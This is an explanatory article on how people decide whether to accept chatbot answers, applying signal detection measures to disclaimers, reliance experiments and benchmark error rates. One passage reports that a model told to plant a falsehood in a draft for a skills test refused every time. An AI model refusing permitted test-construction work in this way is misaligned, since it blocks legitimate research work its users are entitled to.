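# Blanket skepticism and targeted discernment in how people trust AI

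## What is the difference between trusting AI less and trusting it well?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in fluent prose, and some of their answers are wrong, as the companies that make them openly admit. Users have to decide whether to accept each answer, usually without knowing the truth beforehand. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study how people make that decision and how warnings, lessons and different screen designs change it.

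People who learn that an AI makes mistakes can respond with blanket skepticism, which means accepting fewer of its answers, right or wrong. Or they can respond with discernment, which means getting better at telling which answers are wrong (researchers also call this discrimination or sensitivity). Both reduce the number of errors people accept, so they are easy to confuse, but blanket skepticism also leads people to reject more correct answers.

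### Four outcomes

An answer is right or wrong, and the user accepts it or rejects it. That makes four possible outcomes, two of them mistakes:

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts it | Correct decision (a hit) | Over-reliance (a false alarm) |
| The user rejects it | Under-reliance | Correct decision |

Over-reliance means accepting incorrect AI output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Accepting an output means acting on it, such as by copying a figure into a spreadsheet or changing a diagnosis to match the AI's.

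People made both mistakes with machines before chatbots existed. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how operators work with machines such as autopilots and factory controllers, and uses the existing terms misuse and disuse for the two failures. Its examples of misuse include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In its example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills stood to lose the benefit of the equipment. Disuse is harder to notice because a mill that runs slightly worse than it could doesn't prompt an inquiry. Under-reliance on a chatbot is hard to notice for a similar reason, since a user who rejects a correct answer often never learns that it was correct.

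Treating reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting an answer is a simplification, since a user may take half of an answer or accept it only after looking something up. Lee and See knew that reliance on automation is often a matter of degree, but they made the same simplification because it keeps the two kinds of failure easy to discuss.

### One hundred answers

Suppose that an AI gives a user 100 answers, of which 90 are right. The user accepts 81 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, and rejects the other 9 right answers and 4 wrong ones. The correct decisions are the 81 right answers accepted and the 4 wrong ones rejected, 85 in all.

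Now the user reads a warning that AI makes mistakes and starts to doubt every answer. The user accepts 70 right answers instead of 81, and 4 wrong ones instead of 6, so the number of correct decisions falls to 76.

Suppose instead that the user gets help spotting errors, such as a better display of the evidence behind each answer. The user still accepts 81 right answers but now accepts only 2 wrong ones, so correct decisions rise to 89.

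| | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 81 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 85 |
| After a warning that breeds blanket doubt | 70 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 76 |
| After a change that improves discernment | 81 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 89 |

A researcher who counted only the wrong answers accepted would call both changes a success. The warning reduces that count from 6 to 4, and the other change reduces it from 6 to 2. The researcher could report that the warning cut over-reliance by a third, even though under-reliance more than doubled, from 9 right answers rejected to 20. Measuring the share of accepted answers that were wrong has the same problem. With the warning, that share falls from 6 in 87 (about 7%) to 4 in 74 (about 5%), which still looks like an improvement because the calculation leaves out everything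 the user rejected.

The remedy is to record what people do with the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on how to test people's skill at working with an AI assistant, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) note that some experiments on AI advice measure both, while others concentrate on whether people accept wrong advice. They conclude that their own kind of test must measure both whether people catch the AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone.

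The total number of correct decisions is also a flawed measure. Someone who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would make 90 correct decisions, more than any of the three users in the table, but would have no discernment. The total is so high because most of the answers are right and because it counts every mistake as equally bad. If the answers were drug doses, accepting a wrong one might do far more harm than discarding a right one, and the doubtful user with 76 correct decisions could be safer than the user at the start with 85. Discernment, or how well a person can tell right answers from wrong ones, is therefore separate from how readily that person accepts answers in general, which researchers call response bias or the criterion. They measure discernment with d′ (d-prime) and caution with c.

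### Trust that fits the system

Much of the research holds that people should trust an AI as much as it deserves. This is usually called trust calibration, which Lee and See define as the correspondence between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capabilities. They use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds those capabilities, which can lead to misuse, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them, which can lead to disuse.

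A user's acceptance rate can match an AI's reliability on average and still be of little use. If a user knows that the AI is right nine times in ten and so accepts nine in ten of its answers at random, the user can expect to accept 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones out of 100. The acceptance rate equals the AI's reliability, but the user has no idea which answers are wrong. The user at the start of the earlier example also accepted 81 right answers but only 6 wrong ones, and discernment accounts for that difference of three.

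Lee and See have two further terms for what is missing. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when a machine's performance varies widely but the person's trust barely changes. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A person with high functional specificity might trust a chatbot to shorten a letter but distrust it on legal citations. With high temporal specificity, trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the machine's performance, including those caused by a change of situation, while with low temporal specificity it follows only long-term changes.

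Trust that matches a system's average reliability is well calibrated in Lee and See's sense, but it may lack resolution and specificity. Trust needs all three to track reliability from case to case, and this kind of trust comes closest to discernment. Later authors do not always distinguish these terms. Peh and colleagues, citing Lee and See, call reliance calibrated when trust matches the automation's actual reliability "in the situation at hand", which describes case-by-case trust. Readers therefore have to check which meaning an author intends by "calibrated trust".

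A general warning can help a person who believes that a chatbot is never wrong by correcting their false belief about how accurate it is on average. But the warning doesn't help them tell which of the chatbot's next ten answers to trust.

Low trust in automation is not a safe sign of good discernment, and some older findings in Lee and See's review link higher trust to better discernment. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See call the result unexpected, but they found parallels in research on trust between people: high-trust individuals were no more gullible than low-trust ones, and in one study they predicted other people's trustworthiness better. Lee and See suggest that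 trusting people may adjust their trust more readily to each situation, a possibility they say merits further study. Because these findings compare different people, they do not show that making someone more trusting would improve their judgment.

### An attitude and a behavior

The four outcomes above describe reliance, which is different from trust. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. Trust, in their account, is roughly the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They connect the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow.

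Circumstances often keep people from acting on their level of trust. Someone who reads that chatbots get dates wrong may become wary and resolve to check every date, then paste the text in unchecked because the deadline is in ten minutes. Lee and See mention the reverse case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. Workload and people's confidence in their own ability also affect reliance, whatever their level of trust. So a survey in which people report less trust in AI after a warning does not establish that they accept fewer of its answers, or show whether the answers they now reject are wrong.

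A 2024 systematic review by Mehrotra and colleagues, cited in Peters and Scharlau's *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), found that 75% of articles on appropriate trust did not define that term or related ones. Peters and Scharlau define trust as the willingness to rely on AI, given an expectation that this will help in a risky and uncertain situation, and they say they drew partly on Lee and See. Lee and See, however, treat willingness as an intention that follows from trust, and warn that defining trust as an intention invites confusion with other influences on behavior. The slip is small, and Peters and Scharlau guard against this confusion by recording what people do as well as what they report feeling. But if the meaning of trust shifts even in a paper this careful, comparisons between studies that never define it need caution.

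Peters and Scharlau also question whether trust is a single scale with distrust at the bottom. Following organizational research, they treat trust and distrust as related but separate, so a person can have a lot of both. Their example is a user who makes full use of an AI while double-checking certain information. If they are right, "trusting AI less" is ambiguous, because it might mean using the AI less or using it just as much but more cautiously. The only way to tell whether the added caution helps is to count the right and wrong answers people accept.

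### The disclaimers on current chatbots

The measure most users see is a line of small print near the chat box. Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* gives ChatGPT's wording as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* contains nearly the same request, "Please check important information", and advises people to treat ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source".

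Google's chatbot Gemini also has a footer. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes it as "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", while a personal blog post from 2026 quotes it in its title, *Gemini Is AI and Can Make Mistakes*. If the blogger copied it correctly, the newer version omits the advice to check. Google's help page, *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, still tells people to check, and warns them not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice.

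Anthropic asks users not to treat its AI model, Claude, as "a singular source of truth" and to examine Claude's advice closely whenever the stakes are high (help page, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*).

In a transparency note on the consumer version of its assistant Copilot, Microsoft (2026) says it reminds users through the interface that Copilot can make mistakes and encourages them to double-check facts before they act. The terms of use that took effect in October 2025 were blunter, describing Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and adding "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice" (Microsoft, 2025). ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reported that, after some public amusement, Microsoft confirmed that the wording needed an update. Taken literally, the clause amounts to blanket skepticism about a product that Microsoft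 builds into Word and Excel.

A standing warning is the same under every answer, so it gives users true information about the system's average reliability but none about the particular answer above it. A warning to check "important" information sensibly sorts answers by what is at stake, but higher stakes don't make an answer more likely to be wrong. The companies' help pages are more specific. OpenAI lists typical errors, including invented quotations, studies and citations, and cautions that the model can express high confidence in an incorrect answer. Anthropic singles out current events and quotations that look authoritative. A user who remembered these points would have some grounds for doubting one answer more than another, but would have to open a help page to find them.

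Asking users to check an AI's answer is different from asking them to doubt it. A user who looks the fact up will often learn whether the answer was right, and then has a reason to keep or reject it. If the request only makes the user feel less sure, they have nothing but a general unease to go on. Experiments could measure how many users respond in each way.

Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a guideline for people who build AI products, uses Gemini's disclaimer as its example of a technique that may foster appropriate reliance "by reducing overreliance". It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them on a system's actual users.

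## How can caution and discernment be measured separately?

Signal detection theory separately measures how well people can tell two kinds of things apart and how readily they say yes. It began in perception research, as a way to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise, and later spread to research on memory and many other subjects. With AI, people have to tell right answers from wrong ones, and saying yes means accepting an answer.

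### Two distributions and a cut-off

Suppose each answer a chatbot gives leaves the user with some sense of how likely it is to be correct. That sense may come from what the user already knows, or from a detail that doesn't fit. The theory represents it as a position on a line from "surely wrong" on the left to "surely right" on the right.

Some correct answers feel shaky and some wrong answers feel fine, so each kind spreads out along the line. The theory usually assumes that each spread follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. If the user has any discernment, the curve for correct answers sits further to the right, but the two curves overlap.

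The user accepts every answer that feels more correct than a chosen cut-off and rejects the rest. Because the bell curves for right and wrong answers overlap, the user will accept some wrong answers or reject some right ones wherever the cut-off is. Raising the cut-off rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones.

The distance between the centers of the two bell curves is d′, measured in standard deviations (a measure of spread). When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the user accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two centers is c. When c is 0, the user is as likely to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one. The user is stricter when c is positive and more lenient when it is negative.

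### Calculating d′ and c

Nobody can observe these feelings directly, but a researcher can infer them from which answers the user accepts. The hit rate is the share of right answers that the user accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. The function z converts each rate into a point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the center. The share of the area under the curve to the left of that point equals the rate. Half the area lies to the left of the center, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the center, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheet programs can calculate z.

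If a user accepts 84% of right answers, the center of the right-answer bell must lie one standard deviation above the cut-off. If the same user accepts 16% of wrong answers, the center of the wrong-answer bell lies one standard deviation below it. The centers are then two standard deviations apart, which is what subtraction gives:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The formula for c averages the two z values and reverses the sign, so that a higher c means more skepticism:

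c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The user who received 100 answers, 90 of them right, at first accepted 81 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. The hit rate is 81/90, or 0.90, and the false-alarm rate is 6/10, or 0.60. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.60) is 0.25, d′ is 1.03 and c is −0.77.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
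| After a warning that breeds blanket doubt | 78% | 40% | 1.02 | −0.26 |
| After a change that improves discernment | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

The warning moved the cut-off by half a standard deviation but did not change d′, the measure of discernment. The other change doubled d′. All three values of c, the measure of caution, are negative, so even the doubtful user still leans toward accepting.

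In the last row, c rose about as much as in the row above it, even though the discerning user accepts exactly as many right answers as at the start. This is because c is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves. Wrong answers now feel more wrong, so their curve has moved left, which moves the midpoint left too and makes the same cut-off count as stricter. Diagnosing blanket skepticism therefore requires a rise in c without a rise in d′.

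### The ROC curve

A user with a given d′ could place the cut-off anywhere. With a d′ of 1.03, a lenient user accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Those rates fall to 70% and 30% with the cut-off at the midpoint, and to 31% and 6% at a very strict c of 1. Plotting all such pairs, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side, gives the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from engineering). An intervention that changes only caution moves the user along this curve. The doubtful user, at 78% and 40%, is still on the starting user's curve, while the discerning user has moved to a higher one.

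The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve's height in one number. It is 0.5 if people accept right and wrong answers equally often at every level of caution, and 1 if they can separate them perfectly. AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen right answer feels more correct to the user than a randomly chosen wrong one. With bells of equal width, it is about 0.77 for the starting user, 0.76 for the doubtful one and 0.93 for the discerning one.

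Researchers rarely ask people to repeat a task at several levels of caution. They can get the same information from ratings, as Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) explain in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*. On a scale from 1 to 7, the researcher first treats only a rating of 7 as acceptance and calculates the hit and false-alarm rates, which gives one point on the curve. Treating both 6 and 7 as acceptance gives another point, and so on down the scale. The researcher then joins the points with straight lines and calculates the area beneath them. Only the order of the ratings matters, so a scale from 0 to 6 would produce the same curve.

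### Judgments of news

Psychologists also use signal detection theory to study how people judge news. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues argue that earlier studies of why people believe false stories didn't separate skill at telling real stories from fake ones from a habit of calling stories fake. A person who calls every story fake will catch every fake one, so counting the fakes caught doesn't measure skill alone.

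They then show that seemingly rival explanations are often about different quantities, which a single accuracy score would not separate. If people believe fake news out of partisan bias, c should be lower for stories that suit their politics and higher for stories that don't. If they believe it because they don't stop to think, more reflective people should have a higher d′, whichever side a story favors. Both could be true of the same person. Some psychologists also hold that people with strong reasoning skills use them to defend their own side. If so, the partisan gap in c should be widest among the most reflective. Having seen a story before might lower d′, or it might make people readier to call the story real whether it is or not.

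Many studies instead ask people to rate true and false headlines, then subtract the average rating of the false ones from the average rating of the true ones. The result still depends on caution, even though it takes account of both kinds of item. If each acceptance in the 100-answer example counts as 1 and each rejection as 0, the average before the warning is 0.90 for right answers and 0.60 for wrong ones, a difference of 0.30. After the warning, the averages are 0.78 and 0.40, a difference of 0.38. A researcher might report this rise of about a quarter as better discernment, though d′ has not improved. The user's cut-off was at first so lenient that it let most answers of both kinds through, and moving it toward the middle cut off more of the wrong-answer bell than of the right-answer bell. If the user had kept getting stricter past the midpoint, the difference would have shrunk again.

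Higham and colleagues work through the same problem on a seven-point scale. They keep the two bell curves one standard deviation apart and change only how people use the scale. The difference score is 0.997 with evenly spread ratings and 1.184 with stricter ratings. It rises to 2.180 if people mostly answer 1 or 7, although these people are no more discerning or cautious than the first group and only prefer extreme numbers. AUC varies by only 0.019 across the three cases.

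Philip Higham, the lead author, had encountered this as a university teacher. After moving from Canada, where student essays averaged about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark, Higham re-marked a first batch to lower the average to about 62%. Higham's opinion of the essays had not changed. The distinction also matters to a dispute over games that train players to resist misinformation, because in one data set the difference score improved while AUC did not change.

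### The agreement trap

To use any of these formulas on AI advice, a researcher has to decide what counts as accepting it. An obvious definition, counting every case in which the person's final answer matches the AI's, is badly flawed when there are only two possible answers.

Peters and Scharlau had 131 people sort images into two categories, such as real photographs and AI-generated fakes. Working alone, participants had an average d′ of 0.95 for telling the images apart. A person with that d′ and no leaning toward either category gets 68% of the images right. Suppose this person now receives AI advice and ignores it. When the AI is right, the person agrees with it 68% of the time, by also being right. When the AI is wrong, the person agrees with it 32% of the time, by making the same mistake. The formula then gives z(0.68) − z(0.32), or about 0.95, so the person appears fairly good at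 telling good advice from bad despite having ignored all of it.

The calculation assumes that the AI's mistakes are no more common on images that people find hard. If the AI and people tend to fail on the same images, the false impression of discernment is smaller. In the experiment, people's answers matched 85.5% of the right advice and 45.2% of the wrong advice, which gives an apparent d′ of 1.18, not far above what ignoring the AI would have produced.

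The usual remedy is to ask for an answer before showing the advice, then let the person revise it. Only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ are informative, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when the two already agree. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures on this design:

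- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person stayed put.

In signal detection terms, RAIR is a hit rate and 1 minus RSR is a false-alarm rate, and measuring discernment takes both. In the paper's control group, 100 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with plain AI advice. RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%, so people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of 0.04 and a c of 0.56. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but these people mostly kept their first answers, and did so about as often when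 the advice was right as when it was wrong.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a much larger analysis, found a little more discernment. It combined ten datasets on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly 0.63, so people were weak at judging opposing advice and reluctant to take it.

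Some of those datasets contained no first answers, so Berger and colleagues estimated them from a control group that saw no advice. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI about a case, and only 30% of the advised group do, then the advice changed the minds of about a quarter of the people who would have disagreed. This is a reasonable substitute, although it doesn't show which individuals changed their minds.

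The timing of the first answer also matters. Peters and Scharlau collected first answers in a session at least a day before people saw the AI's advice. By their counts, people switched to the AI's answer in 74% of disagreements when it was right and 35% when it was wrong. (Two of the paper's tables swap the columns for switching and not switching.) Some of that switching probably had nothing to do with the advice. The same counts imply that people who had made the same mistake as the AI in the first session gave the right answer a third of the time in the second, despite the AI's wrong advice. People who answer afresh and ignore the AI will sometimes give the same answer as it does, more often when it is right, so they will appear discerning even though they ignored it. Asking for the first answer immediately before the advice largely avoids this problem, but people who have just committed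 to an answer could be more reluctant to give it up than someone who simply asks a chatbot a question.

Researchers have largely adopted the two-step design but not a common score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used the two-step design. Ten reported RAIR, and about as many used the older approach of checking final decisions against right and wrong advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight how often they switched, but neither figure shows whether the advice was worth following. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead compares people with the best result anyone could reach by combining their own predictions with the AI's. It measures the loss from relying too much or too little separately from the loss from failing to tell cases apart,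 and it also requires the person's own prediction.

Scores called "appropriate reliance" can also rise without better discernment. A score that pools right and wrong advice rises whenever people follow more of the advice, provided that most of it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations on following advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as better discernment.

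### Messages that never change

A fixed disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" carries no information about whether the particular answer above it is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why. It multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the probability of seeing the evidence if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. The disclaimer always appears, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change.

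A newcomer who had overestimated the chatbot may still give every answer lower odds of being right, but has no reason to lower the odds further for the wrong ones. Both bell curves then shift left and the distance between them stays the same, which has the same effect as moving the cut-off to the right. The answers also keep the same ranking, so the ROC curve does not change.

A constant message can therefore raise d′ only indirectly, through what the user does after reading it, most obviously checking answers. Suppose the user at the start of the 100-answer example reads a warning, looks up one answer in five at random, always learns the truth, and treats the other answers as before. The hit rate rises from 90% to 92% and the false-alarm rate falls from 60% to 48%, so d′ rises from 1.03 to about 1.46. The expected number of correct decisions rises from 85 to 88. All the new information came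 from the sources the user consulted. If the warning had only made the user more doubtful, without prompting any checks, d′ would have stayed at 1.03 however strongly the warning was worded.

A more specific warning, such as "chatbots invent citations", also stays the same for every answer, but it points to a feature that only some answers have. Whether people can combine several such cues is a separate question.

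This argument affects what an experiment on disclaimers can show. Peters and Scharlau compare chatbot disclaimers with their own instruction to remain skeptical, which some participants read once before starting. Those participants had nothing to look up and could only examine the same image more closely. This design can test whether doubt improves people's judgment, but not how many chatbot users would check an answer with a search engine. To measure that, an experiment must let people check and record whether they do. Even a message that doesn't change d′ may be useful if the stakes justify a stricter cut-off.

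### Where the numbers can mislead

The formula for d′ assumes that the two bells are equally wide. Wrong answers from an AI could easily be more varied than right ones, since some are absurd and others look just like the truth. Suppose the right-answer bell is centered at 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong-answer bell is centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A cut-off at 0 gives a hit rate of 84%, a false-alarm rate of 50% and a d′ of 1.00. Moving the cut-off to 1 lowers the hit rate to 50%, the false-alarm rate to 25% and d′ to 0.67. Only caution has changed, yet d′ has fallen by a third. Batailler and colleagues note that a variant of the theory, with different indices, allows for unequal widths. A researcher with a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can't tell whether the variant is needed, which is a good reason to collect ratings and draw the whole curve.

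A more common problem is having too few wrong answers. The starting user saw only ten and accepted six, which gave a d′ of 1.03. If the user had accepted five, d′ would have been 1.28, and if seven, 0.76. Since one answer changes the estimate by about a quarter of a standard deviation, an experiment needs many wrong answers, many people or both. If someone accepts none of the wrong answers, the false-alarm rate is 0 and d′ is infinite. A standard correction adds half a case to each count, but the result then depends on the length of the test. The corrected rate is 4.5% for someone who accepts none of 10 wrong answers and 0.5% for someone who accepts none of 100, so the person who took the longer test appears more discerning. Peters and Scharlau, who also had far more right advice than wrong, used a Bayesian model that estimates d′ for all participants together and gives less certain estimates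 where there are fewer cases.

Researchers often get around the shortage of AI errors by raising the error rate artificially. Schemmer and colleagues used a system that was 86% accurate, but selected hotel reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Peters and Scharlau invented the advice, making it right about 90% of the time at first, then lowering its accuracy in steps to 45% before raising it again. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, seven of the 22 experiments used a simulated AI. In principle, an artificial error rate does not distort d′, because the formula treats right and wrong answers separately. But people may adjust their caution to the errors they meet, so a value of c measured when half the advice is wrong is a poor guide to how people treat a chatbot that is wrong one time in twenty. It is also hard to call the hotel-review participants under-reliant in any practical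 sense, since the advice they were slow to take was no better than chance.

Planted errors can also differ from the ones AI models usually make. Peh and colleagues, whose test of AI skills asks candidates to check an AI's draft, first instructed the model to state a falsehood. It refused all five times, and sometimes revealed the instruction by explaining why. They now use code to insert errors after the model replies, copying types that published studies have found to be common in machine-written summaries, such as claims that the source doesn't contain.

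### Right answers that look wrong

A test of how well people spot errors must also include correct material, or it will reward people for objecting to everything. Higham and colleagues raise this problem with an experiment on videos that teach people to recognize manipulative techniques. Afterwards, participants saw only statements that used such a technique, so the researchers could not tell whether participants had also started to see manipulation where there was none.

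Some of the correct material must also be surprising. Imagine a draft report in which every planted error is a startling figure and every true sentence is dull. A candidate who strikes out whatever looks startling gets a perfect score, with a high d′ to match. On a real report the same candidate would delete the most interesting true findings and let through any error that sounded ordinary. Peh and colleagues therefore place true and surprising statements beside the errors. (They count a corrected error as a hit. Converting their scores, so that a hit is an accepted correct statement, leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.)

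The researchers work for an institute that is developing the test as a commercial product, and have so far tried its grading rules only on simulated candidates. When they told an AI to play a candidate who over-checks everything, it mostly did careful work instead.

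## When is extra caution worth its cost?

Accepting fewer AI answers across the board is sometimes the right policy, and it may be for a nurse who asks a chatbot about drug doses. Whether this extra caution is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

### The break-even point

In the 100-answer example, the blanket warning made the user reject 2 more wrong answers but also 11 more right ones. The warning therefore helps only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 5.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That ratio could easily be 20 or more for drug doses, so the warning helps there, but it is perhaps 1 for someone looking for a synonym, in which case the warning does more harm than good.

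In the table below, the user loses 1 point for each right answer they reject. For each wrong answer they accept, they lose 1 point in the middle column and 20 points in the last.

| | Loss at a cost ratio of 1 | Loss at a cost ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 10 | 200 |
| Reject every answer | 90 | 90 |
| The user at the start | 15 | 129 |
| After the blanket warning | 24 | 100 |
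| After the change that improves discernment | 11 | 49 |
| Best possible cut-off with a d′ of 1.03 | 10 | 74 |
| Best possible cut-off with a d′ of 2.12 | 7 | 37 |

At a ratio of 20, the warning reduces the user's loss from 129 points to 100. But the user would lose only 90 by ignoring the chatbot altogether, so even with the warning they trust it too much.

### The best cut-off

The two "best possible" rows come from Bayes' rule. Let x be how correct an answer feels, measured from the midpoint between the bell curves for right and wrong answers. If the curves are equally wide, the ratio of the right-answer curve's height to the wrong-answer curve's height at x is e^(d′x). Multiplying this ratio by the AI's overall odds of being right gives the odds that this particular answer is right.

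The user should accept when those odds exceed the cost ratio. Rearranged, the condition is e^(d′x) > β, where

β = (odds that an answer is wrong) × (cost of accepting a wrong answer ÷ cost of rejecting a right one)

Taking logarithms gives the best cut-off:

c* = ln(β) / d′

If 10 in 100 answers are wrong, the odds of a wrong answer are 1 to 9. A cost ratio of 9 then makes β equal to 1 and puts the best cut-off at the midpoint. The user should lean toward accepting answers at lower ratios and rejecting them at higher ones. Peh and colleagues use a more general version that also counts what the user gains from correct decisions. They describe over-reliance as a cut-off too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

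Because the formula for the best c divides by d′, people who are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones need a more extreme cut-off. At a cost ratio of 20, the best c for a user with a d′ of 1.03 is 0.78. That user would accept only about 36 of the 90 right answers, along with about 1 wrong one. A user with a d′ of 2.12 needs a c of only 0.38 and would accept about 68 right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. When the stakes are high, blanket doubt can make up for poor discernment, but it means rejecting many right answers.

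A standing disclaimer also encourages caution on every task, whether the user wants a synonym or a drug dose. Google's advice not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial matters fits the formula better, because it encourages more caution where mistakes do more harm.

### Checking as a third option

A user who can look the answer up doesn't have to accept or reject it unchecked. Suppose a check always reveals the truth and loses the user a quarter of a point, where rejecting a right answer loses one point. At a cost ratio of 20, a user who checks all 100 answers loses 25 points, while a user with a d′ of 2.12 who checks none loses at least 37.

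Discernment still helps the user choose which answers to check. The user with a d′ of 2.12 could check about half the answers, accept most of the rest, and reduce the loss to about 17. The user with a d′ of 1.03 would have to check about 95 of the 100 and would save almost nothing.

Checking an answer is better than accepting it when the chance that it is wrong exceeds the cost of the check divided by the cost of accepting a wrong answer, which here is 0.25/20, or 1.25%. If the answer is more than 75% likely to be wrong, rejecting it outright is better than checking. So when a check costs much less than a mistake, a vague sense that the AI is fallible is reason enough to check. At a cost ratio of 1, the threshold rises to 25%, and checking everything would cost more than the errors do.

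Checking an AI's legal citations can be worth the cost even when fakes are rare. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI. One group of lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations was sanctioned more than $110,000, or nearly $5,000 per fabrication. If looking up a citation takes $10 of a lawyer's time, checking is worth it at that penalty when the chance of a fake is above about 1 in 500. If only one fake in ten led to such a penalty, the threshold would be about 1 in 50.

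### As systems become more accurate

The break-even ratio of 5.5 applies to an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. The warning in the example cut acceptance of right answers by 12.2 percentage points and of wrong answers by 20 points. If it has the same effect on users of a more accurate AI, it will lead them to reject more right answers and prevent them from accepting fewer wrong ones. The break-even ratio is then about 0.61 (12.2 / 20) times the number of right answers per wrong one, so it rises to about 12 for an AI that is wrong 5% of the time and 60 for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

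AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, tests AI models on difficult factual questions. Its main score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score. In November, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. By the spring of 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 57% right and scored 20, which implies that it got 37% wrong. On a more recent version of the leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is right most often, at 68%, and its score of 46 implies that it gets 22% wrong.

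Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54, mostly because it declines so often. The 4.2% "hallucination rate" in Voss's headline is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either got wrong or declined, not among all its answers. If that rate and the score of 54 describe the same version of the model, it got about 56% of the questions right and 1.9% wrong, and declined the rest.

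| Model | Right | Wrong | Share of its answers that are wrong | Break-even cost ratio for the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, November 2025 | Nearly equal | Nearly equal | About 50% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 39% | 0.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56% | 1.9% | 3% | 18 |

A year earlier, blanket doubt about a chatbot's answers to hard factual questions was worthwhile even when mistakes did little harm. With Gemini 4 Carbon, it is worthwhile only when accepting a wrong answer is at least about 18 times as bad as rejecting a right one. With Claude Fable 5.1, that threshold is still below 2, so the appropriate level of caution on the same questions differs greatly between two of the strongest models.

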